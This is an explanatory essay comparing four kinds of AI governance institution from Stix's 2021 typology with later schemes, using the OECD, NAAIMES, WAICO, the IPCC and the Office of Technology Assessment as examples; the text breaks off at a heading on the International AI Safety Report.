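# Coordinator, analyzer, developer and investigator: four kinds of institution for governing AI

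## What are the four kinds of AI governance body, and where does the distinction come from?

AI governance is the mix of laws, agreements, standards and institutions through which governments and others steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of these institutions are national, such as a regulator or a government testing institute. Others are intergovernmental organizations, whose members are states. A formal intergovernmental organization, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), has a founding document, usually a treaty. An informal one, such as the G7 group of large advanced economies, has no legal status and often little or no staff. The political scientist Julia Morse, writing in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), counted more than 300 formal and about 150 informal organizations across all areas of cooperation between states.

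*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of new AI institution by what they are meant to do: coordinate, analyze, develop policy or investigate. Charlotte Stix, then a doctoral candidate at Eindhoven University of Technology, started from an institution's mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that its founding text gives it, rather than from which countries to invite or which famous organization to copy.

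### Why ask before the body exists

The paper appeared in September 2021, five months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Until then, most governmental work on AI had been soft governance, meaning non-binding principles and guidelines such as those of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. Stix expected the move to hard governance, meaning binding and enforceable rules, to require more specialized institutions, but the proposals at the time were mostly for coordination. For instance, a policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative proposed a G20 committee to coordinate AI governance, preceded by a looser forum.

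Stix argues for settling an institution's purpose early because institutions are hard to change once they exist, and large international ones struggle to take up new concerns. Experts disagree about where AI is heading, so nobody can write a mandate today that is certain to fit the systems of later decades. Governments surprised by events also tend to use the bodies and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than creating new ones. The design of the first AI institutions will therefore constrain or speed up whatever governments try later, and deciding not to found a body will have lasting effects too.

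The strength of this argument depends on how hard institutions are to change, and the record is mixed. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began in 1989 as a G7 initiative. By Morse's account, it has since grown to 39 members and added standards on the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation, without a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, also gained powers, but slowly. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) relays the timeline that critics cite: foundation in 1957, a first document on safeguards in 1961, a leading role in non-proliferation after the treaty of 1968, and stronger verification powers only in 1997. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that mandates can change, and that the bigger problem for AI is that changing a formal one may take decades.

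Purpose is the first of three axes along which Stix describes an institution. The second is geography, meaning who the members are and where the body has jurisdiction. The third is capacity, which covers both equipment (computing power, data, test facilities) and people. Equipment matters to Stix because a body that cannot run its own tests has to rely on others to tell it what is technically possible, and they may have an interest in the answer.

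The axes are not fully independent. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen international AI governance instruments and institutions by how they admit members, how they are organized and what they prioritize. The bodies that screen members for shared values also lean toward rights and safety, while those open to every state were more willing to put sovereignty and development first. So when founders choose a body's members, they are probably also partly choosing its purpose.

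### One flaw-finding model, four bodies

To see how the four roles differ, suppose an AI company finishes a new model, and its testers discover that it finds flaws in software far better than anything before it. That skill can help programmers repair software or thieves break into it.

A coordinator aligns the work of its members, or of other institutions, without commanding them. Stix's examples include the United Nations, the G20, NATO and the European Data Protection Board, which links the EU's national privacy regulators. In the invented case, six national cybersecurity agencies might all be testing the model in different ways and sending contradictory warnings to software makers. A coordinator would bring the agencies together, divide up the testing and settle on a single channel for warnings. It would need to know what each agency is doing and is allowed to share, but almost nothing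 about the model's inner workings. It produces a common plan, which any member can ignore. It still has some power because efforts that do not fit the plan lose support, and Stix points out that the efforts with the most resources have the best chance of determining the plan.

An analyzer gathers evidence and gives decision-makers its conclusions, ideally with a statement of how sure its analysts are. Stix cites the European Parliament's Think Tank, which writes studies for members of the parliament, and the AI Index, which tracks technical progress. Here the analyzer would compare the model with human experts and older models, estimate how soon rival companies will match it, and check whether programmers can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. For that it needs the model itself, or at least the company's test records. Stix sees this as the weak point, because an analyzer that relies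 on private information depends on the provider to make it complete and accurate. Whoever commissions the work can also narrow it by how they phrase the question. For example, a government that asks only whether the model endangers the power grid won't learn about risks to hospitals.

A developer, in Stix's sense, drafts policies, standards or legal texts ready for adoption. It proposes how to close the gaps an analyzer reports. It might draft a rule that companies must test every new model for this ability before release, and must give the makers of widely used software sixty days' warning. To write that rule, it needs the analyzer's findings. It also needs to know the existing law, the cost of the tests, how long repairs usually take and what legislators will accept, which the analyzer can do without. It produces a text with definitions, a threshold and a deadline. This could be a bill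 or a standard, which is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or manage something, and which binds nobody until a law or a contract requires it. Stix lists standardization with the "harder" forms of governance, whereas Maas and Villalobos put the International Organization for Standardization among the makers of soft law. Both make sense, depending on whether a law refers to the standard. Stix adds that decision-makers must be likely to adopt what a developer proposes, or it is just another think tank. The paper gives no clear-cut existing example. In practice, ministries, agencies and the European Commission share the job, and Stix imagines something more independent of them.

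Finally, an investigator checks whether the company followed the rule. Stix models this body on watchdogs such as the European Court of Auditors, the European Ombudsman and the inspectors general of US federal agencies. It needs test logs, dates and internal messages, and a legal right to get them. Stix distinguishes investigators that rely on public documents and goodwill from those that can demand everything. The investigator reports compliance or breach to whoever can act on the finding. While the sixty-day warning remains a voluntary promise, an investigator can embarrass the company but cannot establish a violation of law. Stix therefore expects investigation to be worthwhile mainly after a measure has moved from soft to hard governance.

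Stix suggests that one could see the four as links in a chain, "increasing in complexity, power and impact". The case partly supports this, since it starts with a plan that members can ignore and ends with a finding that could cost the company money. But the ranking describes typical mandates, and an unusual mandate can reverse it. Stix counts Amnesty International as an investigator, though it can't compel anyone to act, and allows that an analyzer's recommendations might be binding. An analyzer whose advice a government must follow has more power than Amnesty. Stix also expects real institutions to mix the roles.

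### Two developers and two investigators

Like "investigator", "developer" has a second meaning outside Stix's work. In most writing on AI, a developer is someone who builds AI systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists "develop frontier AI" as something an international body might do, meaning building cutting-edge models. A developer of rules needs lawyers and political standing, and it fails if nobody adopts its drafts. A developer of technology, meaning a public or international body that builds AI systems or safety techniques itself, needs chips, engineers and strong security to prevent the theft of its models. Stix has proposed both kinds. Maas and Villalobos describe a separate plan of Stix's for a European AI "megaproject", with a central headquarters and a network of affiliated laboratories. A firm that builds AI is best called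 an AI company, to distinguish it from both.

Stix's investigator is an inspector, who checks whether someone kept the rules, whereas an accident investigator asks why something went wrong. Suppose the company tested its model and gave its sixty days' warning, but attackers shut down a hospital anyway. An inspector would find that the company had complied, but an accident investigator would still have to work out why the attack succeeded. The cause might be a slow repair, a badly chosen deadline or a rule that missed the real danger. Stix's point about soft and hard governance applies only to the inspector. Accidents happen with or without binding rules, so an accident investigator could be useful long before such rules exist.

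### What two later schemes add

Interest in new AI institutions rose sharply in 2023, and two typologies from that year have stayed in use. Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, began with eight functions that might be needed internationally. They grouped these into four model institutions: a Commission on Frontier AI, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, a Frontier AI Collaborative and an AI Safety Project. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) They did not argue that this grouping was the best. Maas and Villalobos instead reviewed the literature and sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still cites the seven as a catalogue of the options.

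Neither scheme lines up neatly with Stix's. The names in parentheses in the third column are the model institutions that would perform each function.

| Role | Among Stix's four? | Function in Ho and colleagues | Model in Maas and Villalobos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | Yes | Support implementation of standards (Advanced AI Governance Organization) | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
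| Analyzer | Yes | Build consensus on opportunities and risks (Commission on Frontier AI) | Scientific consensus-building |
| Developer of rules | Yes | Set safety norms and standards (Advanced AI Governance Organization) | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
| Investigator: inspector | Yes | Monitor compliance (Advanced AI Governance Organization, possibly) | Enforcement of standards or restrictions, in its monitoring part |
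| Investigator: accident investigator | No | No function of its own | No model of its own |
| Developer of technology | No | Conduct or support AI safety research (AI Safety Project); develop frontier AI (Frontier AI Collaborative) | International joint research |
| Enforcer | Mentioned as out of scope | Control AI inputs, such as chips and data | Enforcement of standards or restrictions, in its bans, licenses and export controls |
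| Emergency responder | No | No function of its own | Stabilization and emergency response |
| Distributor of benefits | No | Distribute and enable access to AI (Frontier AI Collaborative) | Distribution of benefits or access |

Maas and Villalobos use "coordination" more broadly than Stix, whose coordinator commands no one. Their coordination model includes bodies that regulate a technology in detail and require states to comply, and their main example is the World Trade Organization. They also classify Stix's hypothetical European AI Agency as a coordination body, though they describe it as an analyzer and a developer of policy. The Advanced AI Governance Organization is just as hard to classify, since it would write standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check the results.

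The lower rows of the table show what Stix leaves out. Stix acknowledges one of these omissions, enforcement, naming the European Court of Justice as an example of an enforcer but not pursuing the subject, and leaves open whether an investigator should be able to reprimand. So if an inspector finds that the company skipped its test, none of the four roles includes fining the company or stopping the sale. This gap may matter less than it seems, because enforcement does not always require a separate body. Ho and colleagues point to civil aviation, where states themselves keep out flights from jurisdictions without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. They suggest that states could restrict AI imports in a similar way.

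Emergency response is a bigger gap. A study, a draft law or an inspection would come too late if attackers got hold of the model's list of unrepaired flaws. Maas and Villalobos describe bodies that give early warning and coordinate the response. Their precedents include the Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the world's financial system, and the WHO's procedure for declaring an international health emergency. They found relatively few such proposals for AI, but *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites the WHO's binding rules on epidemic reporting as a precedent. Stix says a coordinator should be able to react fast to a crisis like COVID-19, so a well-prepared coordinator might fill part of the gap.

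Stix's four roles also leave out the distribution of benefits. The people who maintain hospital software in a poor country, for example, may be unable to afford the model that could find its flaws. Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and share it, much as the Gavi partnership supplies vaccines to low-income countries. They list repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure among its possible uses, but warn that a system good enough to protect infrastructure carries an exceptional risk of misuse. Of Stix's omissions, this one probably looks most serious now. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues found that China's planned World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has development and the gap in AI capability between countries as its main focus.

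### Where the familiar comparisons come from

Stix's own examples are mostly European bodies and general intergovernmental organizations. People now usually compare AI governance bodies to ICAO, the IAEA, the European physics laboratory CERN, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. These comparisons come mainly from later work, and Microsoft called 2023 a year of "high-level institutional analogies". A few are older. For example, Maas and Villalobos note that in 2018 France and Canada first conceived what became the Global Partnership on AI as a panel like the IPCC. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) traces proposals built on these precedents through the literature, most of them from 2023 and 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the IAEA's safeguards, its system of nuclear accounting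 and inspection, the most frequently cited model.

A call for "an IAEA for AI" is vague because the IAEA does several jobs. Maas and Villalobos use it as an example under three of their seven models, because it helps regulate, inspects, and keeps a bank of nuclear fuel for countries that need access. After a workshop with experts on these organizations, Microsoft concluded that the choice of analogy matters less than the choice of functions. Microsoft would be subject to many of the rules, so its view of what governance needs is not neutral. But the UN's AI Advisory Body (2023) also focused on functions, proposing seven in its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

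Starting from purpose also has limits. Guey and colleagues cite an earlier study by Geith and others, who coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found them "only weakly differentiated by function". That could be because founders ignored the question of purpose, and the field would work better if they had asked it. It could also be because institutions drift toward the same few activities whatever their founders intend, in which case a clear mandate helps less than Stix hoped. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay on a later book by Maas, raises a different objection, that nobody can separate the design of institutions from the distribution of power. Stix acknowledged the geopolitical side and put much of it outside the paper's scope. It would matter immediately for the flaw-finding model, because the company's home government could decide whether any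 of the four bodies gets to see the model.

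## What can a coordinating body achieve without the power to command?

A coordinator is the least affected of the four kinds of body when a government keeps a model secret, because it works with whatever its members choose to share. The OECD's work on AI shows that a body its members are free to ignore can still shape a law.

In 2018 the OECD convened an expert group of more than fifty people from governments, companies, universities and trade unions. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted a non-binding recommendation that drew on the group's work. A month later the G20, including non-OECD members China and Russia, endorsed principles taken from that text. The OECD then opened an online observatory where governments could compare their AI policies. In November 2023 its members agreed on a new definition of "AI system", and the EU's AI Act of 2024 uses almost the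 same words. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a separate group of governments that had many of the same members and had worked on similar subjects for four years.

That history includes everything a coordinator normally does. By convening people, the host gets some say over who attends and what they discuss. When members share information, each can skip work that another has finished, and sometimes two organizations find that they are duplicating each other. An endorsement lends one body's prestige to another's text. The shared definition probably had the most effect, because it now helps determine which products fall under a binding law. The OECD couldn't have ordered that, but EU legislators chose the wording partly so that their law would match what other countries use.

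### When an agreement holds by itself

Whether members stick to an agreement depends mostly on what they would gain by breaking it. Suppose two countries each want AI companies to pass a safety test, and each prefers its own. If both adopt the first country's test, that country gets a benefit of 3 and the other gets 2. If both adopt the second country's test, the benefits are reversed. If they choose different tests, companies face double the work and both countries get 0. Once both have adopted the first test, the second country would drop from 2 to 0 by leaving, so a coordinator only has to get them to agree on a test, and nobody has to enforce the agreement. Each country still gets 3 instead of 2 if its own test is chosen, which is why governments like to write the first draft.

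Now suppose the two countries promise to hold back risky models until outsiders have tested them. If both keep the promise, each gets 3. If one breaks it, that country gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both break it, each gets 2. Each country does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does. A coordinator can help a little by making breaches more visible and by bringing the same governments back every year, so that a government that cheats loses trust later. But it can't change the payoffs by itself. Many worries about frontier AI look more like this second case.

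### Orchestration

Stix mentions that other writers call a similar role the "orchestrator". The fullest account is *International Organizations as Orchestrators* (2015), edited by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl. Orchestration means governing through willing intermediaries by convening, supporting and endorsing them, without legal authority over them. The intermediary has something the orchestrator lacks, such as technical staff or access to companies. It cooperates because it wants roughly the same result and because the orchestrator can bring it money, information or standing. For example, the UN Environment Programme had no authority over companies, but in the late 1990s it backed a group of American non-profits writing a standard for environmental reporting. Their project became the Global Reporting Initiative, and thousands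 of companies now use its standards.

The theory also predicts when a weak body will have no influence. An orchestrator needs intermediaries that already share its aim, since it can't discipline any that drift. It needs "focality", meaning that others in the field look to it first. Its member states also have to leave it some room to act, which they are more likely to do if they disagree among themselves or don't watch it closely.

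The first of these conditions is harder to meet in AI. AI companies have the most technical staff and computing power, so a coordinator will want them as intermediaries, but they are also the organizations whose behavior it hopes to change. They will gladly help write a common test, but have less reason to help when the result could delay a release.

### What older coordinators managed

The G20 worked best in a crisis. In April 2009, with no staff of its own and no legal powers, it agreed to triple the International Monetary Fund's lending resources to $750 billion and turned a loose forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board. This orchestration had an unusual advantage, because the G20's leaders controlled most of the votes in the institutions they were instructing. It also depended on shared fear, and by the following year, when the worst had passed, the members were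 arguing over whether to keep spending or cut their deficits.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), founded in 1865, shows how long coordination can last when members' interests align. It keeps the international register of radio frequencies, and registered stations have a recognized claim to protection from interference. The rules are legally binding, but the ITU cannot punish anyone. Countries mostly comply because a transmitter that drowns out its neighbor usually suffers interference too. Compliance breaks down when a government wants to cause interference. In 2010 Iran was jamming foreign satellite broadcasts, and the ITU's radio board could do little more than urge it to stop.

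The European Data Protection Board, which Stix lists as a coordinator, also has some power to command its members. Much of its work is coordination. After Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, for example, the board set up a task force so that national regulators would investigate OpenAI along similar lines. But when those regulators disagree on a cross-border case, the board can settle the dispute with a binding decision. In 2023 the Irish regulator planned not to fine Meta for transferring data to the United States, but the board instructed it to impose a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. Some of the data protection board's influence therefore comes from a power that the EU didn't give to the AI Board, which links its national AI authorities.

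### Two early designs for AI

Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach proposed "governance coordinating committees" for new technologies in *Coordinating Technology Governance* (2015), and later adapted the idea to AI and robotics. They thought legislation was too slow for these fields, and that the many groups writing principles and codes were paying little attention to each other. A committee with a small staff would track who was doing what, look for gaps and overlaps, warn of problems early and bring the right people together to deal with them, but it would not regulate anyone. They compared it to the conductor of an orchestra, and wanted it to stand apart from government so that all sides could trust it.

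A new committee outside government has no particular claim on anyone's attention, and it needs somebody to pay for it and choose its members. The G20 committee that Thorsten Jelinek, Wallach and Danil Kerimi proposed in the Global Solutions Initiative's policy brief would have drawn its standing from the G20, which already brings together the leaders of the largest economies, including the United States and China, and had endorsed AI principles in 2019. But relying on the G20 would have excluded most countries, and the committee's priorities could have shifted with each year's presidency.

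### The coordinators that exist now

Governments have since built several coordinators that differ from both designs and from each other.

| Body | Members | Mandate | Secretariat | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states; companies, academics and civil society also attend | Discussion of AI governance | UN staff, with two ambassadors as co-chairs | Periodic meetings and a co-chairs' summary |
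| OECD, including GPAI | 44 countries at the 2024 merger | Put the OECD's AI principles into practice; share policies and research | Permanent OECD staff in Paris | Principles, definitions, policy database, expert reports |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) | Nine countries and the EU | Better methods for testing advanced AI | Britain acts as coordinator | Joint tests and best-practice documents |
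| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Access to civilian AI, training, alignment of policies and standards | In Shanghai, still forming | Founding agreement, not yet in force in early November 2026 |

The Global Dialogue has the widest membership and the most limited mandate. It first met for two days in Geneva in July 2026. Before the session, one co-chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, told UN News that it was the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance (interview reprinted in Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The Dialogue accompanies a separate UN scientific panel. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, argues that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding rules on AI.

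NAAIMES does the most technical work. It links government AI institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. When it began in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes reported on a joint test of a Meta model. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which institutes need to know before they rely on each other's tests. NAAIMES (2026) published best practices for third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test AI systems.

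### What the Shanghai agreement gives and withholds

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. The agreement gives WAICO six functions, according to Magliveras's article-by-article account. WAICO is to run a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, and to help them build AI skills and capacity. It is to "align and coordinate" their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to support joint science and open-source software. It is also to promote global governance in step with the UN's process and to cooperate with other international organizations.

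Nothing on that list lets WAICO inspect a laboratory, demand information from an AI company or penalize a member, and the agreement restricts it to civilian AI. In Stix's terms it is a coordinator, though the supply-and-demand platform also makes it a distributor of benefits. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding principles and guidelines. That's possible, but it would go well beyond a mandate to "align", and members that dislike the result can leave with a year's notice.

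WAICO has more power to make internal decisions than many coordinators. A Council of all the members seeks consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of those present and voting, as long as two-thirds of the membership attends. If all 38 founding members ratify, 26 make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could outvote the other eight. The Council also approves new members and sets yearly contributions. Other governments, companies and individuals may give money if the Council agrees and the gift doesn't distort the organization's purposes.

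The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify. Magliveras worries that WAICO could open with just three members and that its future would be in doubt if others were slow to follow. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that there were 38 founding members and that preparations for full operation were still under way.

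### Do Stix's objections hold?

Stix warned that a coordinator amplifies its members' shared interests, that its founders set its direction, and that a wide membership slows it down.

The example of NAAIMES supports the warning about interests. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. It added that the preliminary consensus from the December 2025 meeting in San Diego reflected many of the institute's efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing. This is NIST's account of its own influence, and experts may just have agreed about good practice. But it fits Stix's expectation that the members with the most resources will tend to determine the common position. That position also affects countries that had no part in setting it, since NAAIMES expects businesses and governments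 outside the network to need the same measurement science. This may do little harm when the position concerns a testing method, because most governments want accurate tests. It would matter more if the network had to decide which risks to test for.

WAICO looks like strong evidence that founders set the agenda. In July 2025, CGTN's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) described the Chinese plan as a platform for matching supply with demand, headquartered in Shanghai. The agreement signed a year later put the headquarters in Shanghai and listed the matching platform first among the organization's functions. Other members may well have wanted the platform too, because many of them need access to AI they can't build. Still, if WAICO starts with a handful of ratifications, the early members will probably write the procedural and financial rules that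 later members join under.

The history of NAAIMES suggests otherwise. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with a mission statement on "AI safety research, testing, and guidance". In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and took measurement as its focus. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. But earlier that year, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The founders' agenda lasted about thirteen months, until the governments of two leading founders wanted something else. Stix's point may therefore be more accurate if applied to whichever members are strongest at the time, with founders keeping control only while they are among them.

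The three newer bodies moved at roughly the speeds Stix would expect. NAAIMES, with ten members, launched six months after a joint statement in Seoul. WAICO, with 29, took about a year from proposal to signature. After its Pact for the Future of September 2024, the UN took eleven months to settle the Dialogue's terms of reference and almost another year to hold the first session. Three cases can't prove much, and a treaty is harder to agree on than a network. WAICO's pace also suggests that the number of members matters less when one country prepares the proposal and the others decide whether to join. Its voting rule should keep later decisions moving too, though an outvoted member may ignore them.

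### What wide membership buys

The usual reply is that a legitimate process has to be slow. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Global Dialogue, told UN News that companies in two countries build most frontier AI and everyone else lives with the results. Governments that had no part in an agreement have less reason to follow it, and a coordinator without powers needs them to follow it willingly.

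There is some evidence that powerful states value this as well. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* discusses Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, but it gave up some control to get the benefits of an international body. But the same overview notes that the United States never joined the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the deep ocean floor and has no weighted voting. Equal votes made that body more acceptable to many countries but less acceptable to the United States, whose participation mattered a great deal. This trade-off is sharper for AI because so few countries host the leading companies. A coordinator could have 190 members and still have little effect on how frontier models are built if those countries stayed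 out.

### Rival coordinators

AI governance now has several overlapping institutions with no single body above them, which political scientists call a regime complex. Some of the overlap is harmless. The OECD and GPAI merged once it was obvious that they served many of the same governments. WAICO is different because no Western country signed its agreement, and China belongs to neither NAAIMES nor the OECD. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* describes WAICO as a bid for a parallel governance structure outside Western influence.

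Rivalry weakens each coordinator because it is no longer the one obvious place for everyone to converge. If two groups of countries settle on different tests, each has coordinated internally, but a company that sells to both still has to pass two tests. Nobody knows yet whether this will happen. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European standardization project in China, leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards in practice. It notes that most WAICO members have limited technology of their own, which would make it hard for them to propose an alternative.

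Smaller countries can also benefit from the competition, because each side has to offer something to win supporters. At the same Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries. Some governments have joined both camps. Kenya is a member of NAAIMES and signed the WAICO agreement, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both GPAI and WAICO. Stix expected those with the most resources to hedge by joining several coordinators, but here middle-income countries are doing so, while the United States and China stay out of each other's groups. The four countries in both camps could carry information between them, and they have a good reason to push for compatible standards, since they would otherwise have to deal with two sets.

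Coordinating bodies can't do much about the harder problem of restraint between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in frontier AI. NAAIMES includes only the United States and WAICO only China, so neither can host a promise that binds companies in both. Of the coordinators discussed here, only the UN and the G20 have both governments as members, and neither tests models. SESEC reports that the WAICO agreement lets its Council admit non-member states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, so the OECD could ask for that status. NAAIMES is a network of institutes rather than an intergovernmental organization, so its member governments would probably have to apply one by one.

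## How does a body that analyzes risks produce findings that governments accept?

Governments that can't agree on what to do about AI may still agree on the facts. The UN created a scientific panel alongside the Global Dialogue with that hope. But an analyzer writes for both scientists, who trust findings that no interested party could edit, and governments, which more readily accept findings they had some part in. Accepting a finding can mean endorsing the text, no longer disputing it in later negotiations, or changing policies because of it, and endorsement doesn't guarantee the other two.

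An analyzer probably finds it harder to stay independent as it gains influence, because people who would lose from its findings have more reason to interfere. Stix points out that an analyzer matters more when decision-makers are likely to adopt its conclusions, and that this affects its political and financial independence.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports, mostly as unpaid volunteers. They assess published research and do no new research for the IPCC. A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, from the last completed cycle, had 234 authors from 66 countries. It drew on about 14,000 papers, and reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on the drafts.

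The rules of the IPCC (2013) divide the work into these steps:

1. Scoping. Governments, observer organizations and the IPCC's elected leadership, called the Bureau, nominate experts, who meet to draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to have the report written, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget.
2. Choosing authors. Governments and observer organizations nominate candidates, but the Bureau makes the choice and can add people from outside the lists. It aims for a range of scientific views, and normally for at least two authors from developing countries.
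3. Drafting. The authors work mainly from peer-reviewed literature. They have to describe opposing views that have significant support, and to state uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" means at least 90 percent.
4. Review. Experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then get at least eight weeks for the second. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.
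5. Approval. Delegates from the member governments go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until nobody objects. They "accept" the much longer underlying report as a whole, and its cover has to state that they have not approved it in detail.

*Governmental Approval*, by the social scientist Kari De Pryck, draws on IPCC sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. Governments usually take a week to approve a summary. When delegates object to a sentence, the authors suggest another wording. If that fails, the chair may send the objectors to a "huddle" at the back of the room or to a separate "contact group", co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If they still disagree, the IPCC can record the dissent or the governments can delete the sentence.

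A single adjective can matter a lot in these sessions. In Madrid in 1995, the draft summary described an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after a long argument the delegates settled on "discernible".

Delegates can't simply overrule the authors. De Pryck explains that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors still come under pressure to compromise, but they can resist. The philosopher John Broome, who helped write a 2014 report, recalled that governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice until the authors threatened to resign. The delegates found a compromise the next day.

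### What approval buys and what it costs

The main benefit of approval is that governments take ownership of the summary. Once a government has approved a sentence, other governments expect it not to question that sentence in climate negotiations. The summary is also the part of the report that people use. *The Politics of Approval* describes how its sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, news coverage and UN documents. Campaign groups have used approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy. De Pryck found that most of the governments' comments also made the summary clearer, and that some usefully checked abstract statements against reality.

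The drawback is that governments can remove whatever might hurt them in a negotiation. In 2014 they fought over a graph that sorted countries' greenhouse gas emissions by income group, and over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both were relevant to the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers rather than for them. The income graph stayed in the underlying report, which is public but has far fewer readers than the summary.

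Approving a report makes it more awkward for a government to dispute the findings, but doesn't always mean the government accepts them. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but stated for the record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report.

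Control over the schedule can also cause trouble. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments had again failed to agree on a timeline for the next set of IPCC reports. Many wanted them finished in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read the drafts. A delay of a year or two probably does little harm in climate science, because the main conclusions change slowly, but an AI report delayed that long would describe systems that few people still used.

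### The ozone panels and the Office of Technology Assessment

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to control chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that governments can accept findings without approving the text. The treaty requires members to reassess its controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Three panels now cover the atmospheric science, the environmental effects of ozone loss, and the technology and economics of substitutes. The panels write their own conclusions and deliver them to the members, who then negotiate over the controls.

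The original treaty would have halved industrialized countries' use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, after the first assessments, the members decided to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The treaty also made it easy to act on new findings, because members can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers without a new round of ratifications, and the tighter limits bind every member.

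The technology panel included engineers from companies that used the chemicals. They had a stake in the result, but they also knew which substitutes worked. If one of them claimed that CFCs were irreplaceable for a particular use, a competitor who had already switched to a substitute could correct the claim.

The panels' design explains only part of this. CFCs had few producers and were far cheaper to replace than fossil fuels, so governments had less reason to dispute the science. Still, the treaty meant that the panels reported to governments that had already promised to make a decision, an advantage the IPCC lacked when it started.

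The US Office of Technology Assessment served a single legislature, Congress, which created it in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, evenly divided between the parties, oversaw it. Congressional committees asked for studies, and the office's staff wrote them with help from outside advisers. The studies usually set out options and their likely consequences without recommending one, which helped the office avoid accusations of taking sides. It produced about 750 studies.

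In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own spending ended the office's funding, which was roughly $22 million a year. Critics called the office slow because a major study often took more than a year, and legislators sometimes had to vote before it was ready. Some Republicans also remembered the office's skeptical work on missile defense in the 1980s. Its careful neutrality may have protected its reputation, but it didn't win enough supporters willing to fight for its budget. The law that established the office is still in force, but the office has no funding.

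The IPCC is slower, but a single government can't close it. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave, and the IPCC carried on. An AI analyzer that depends on one government for its money or its audience risks being closed, as the Office of Technology Assessment was.

### The International AI Safety Report

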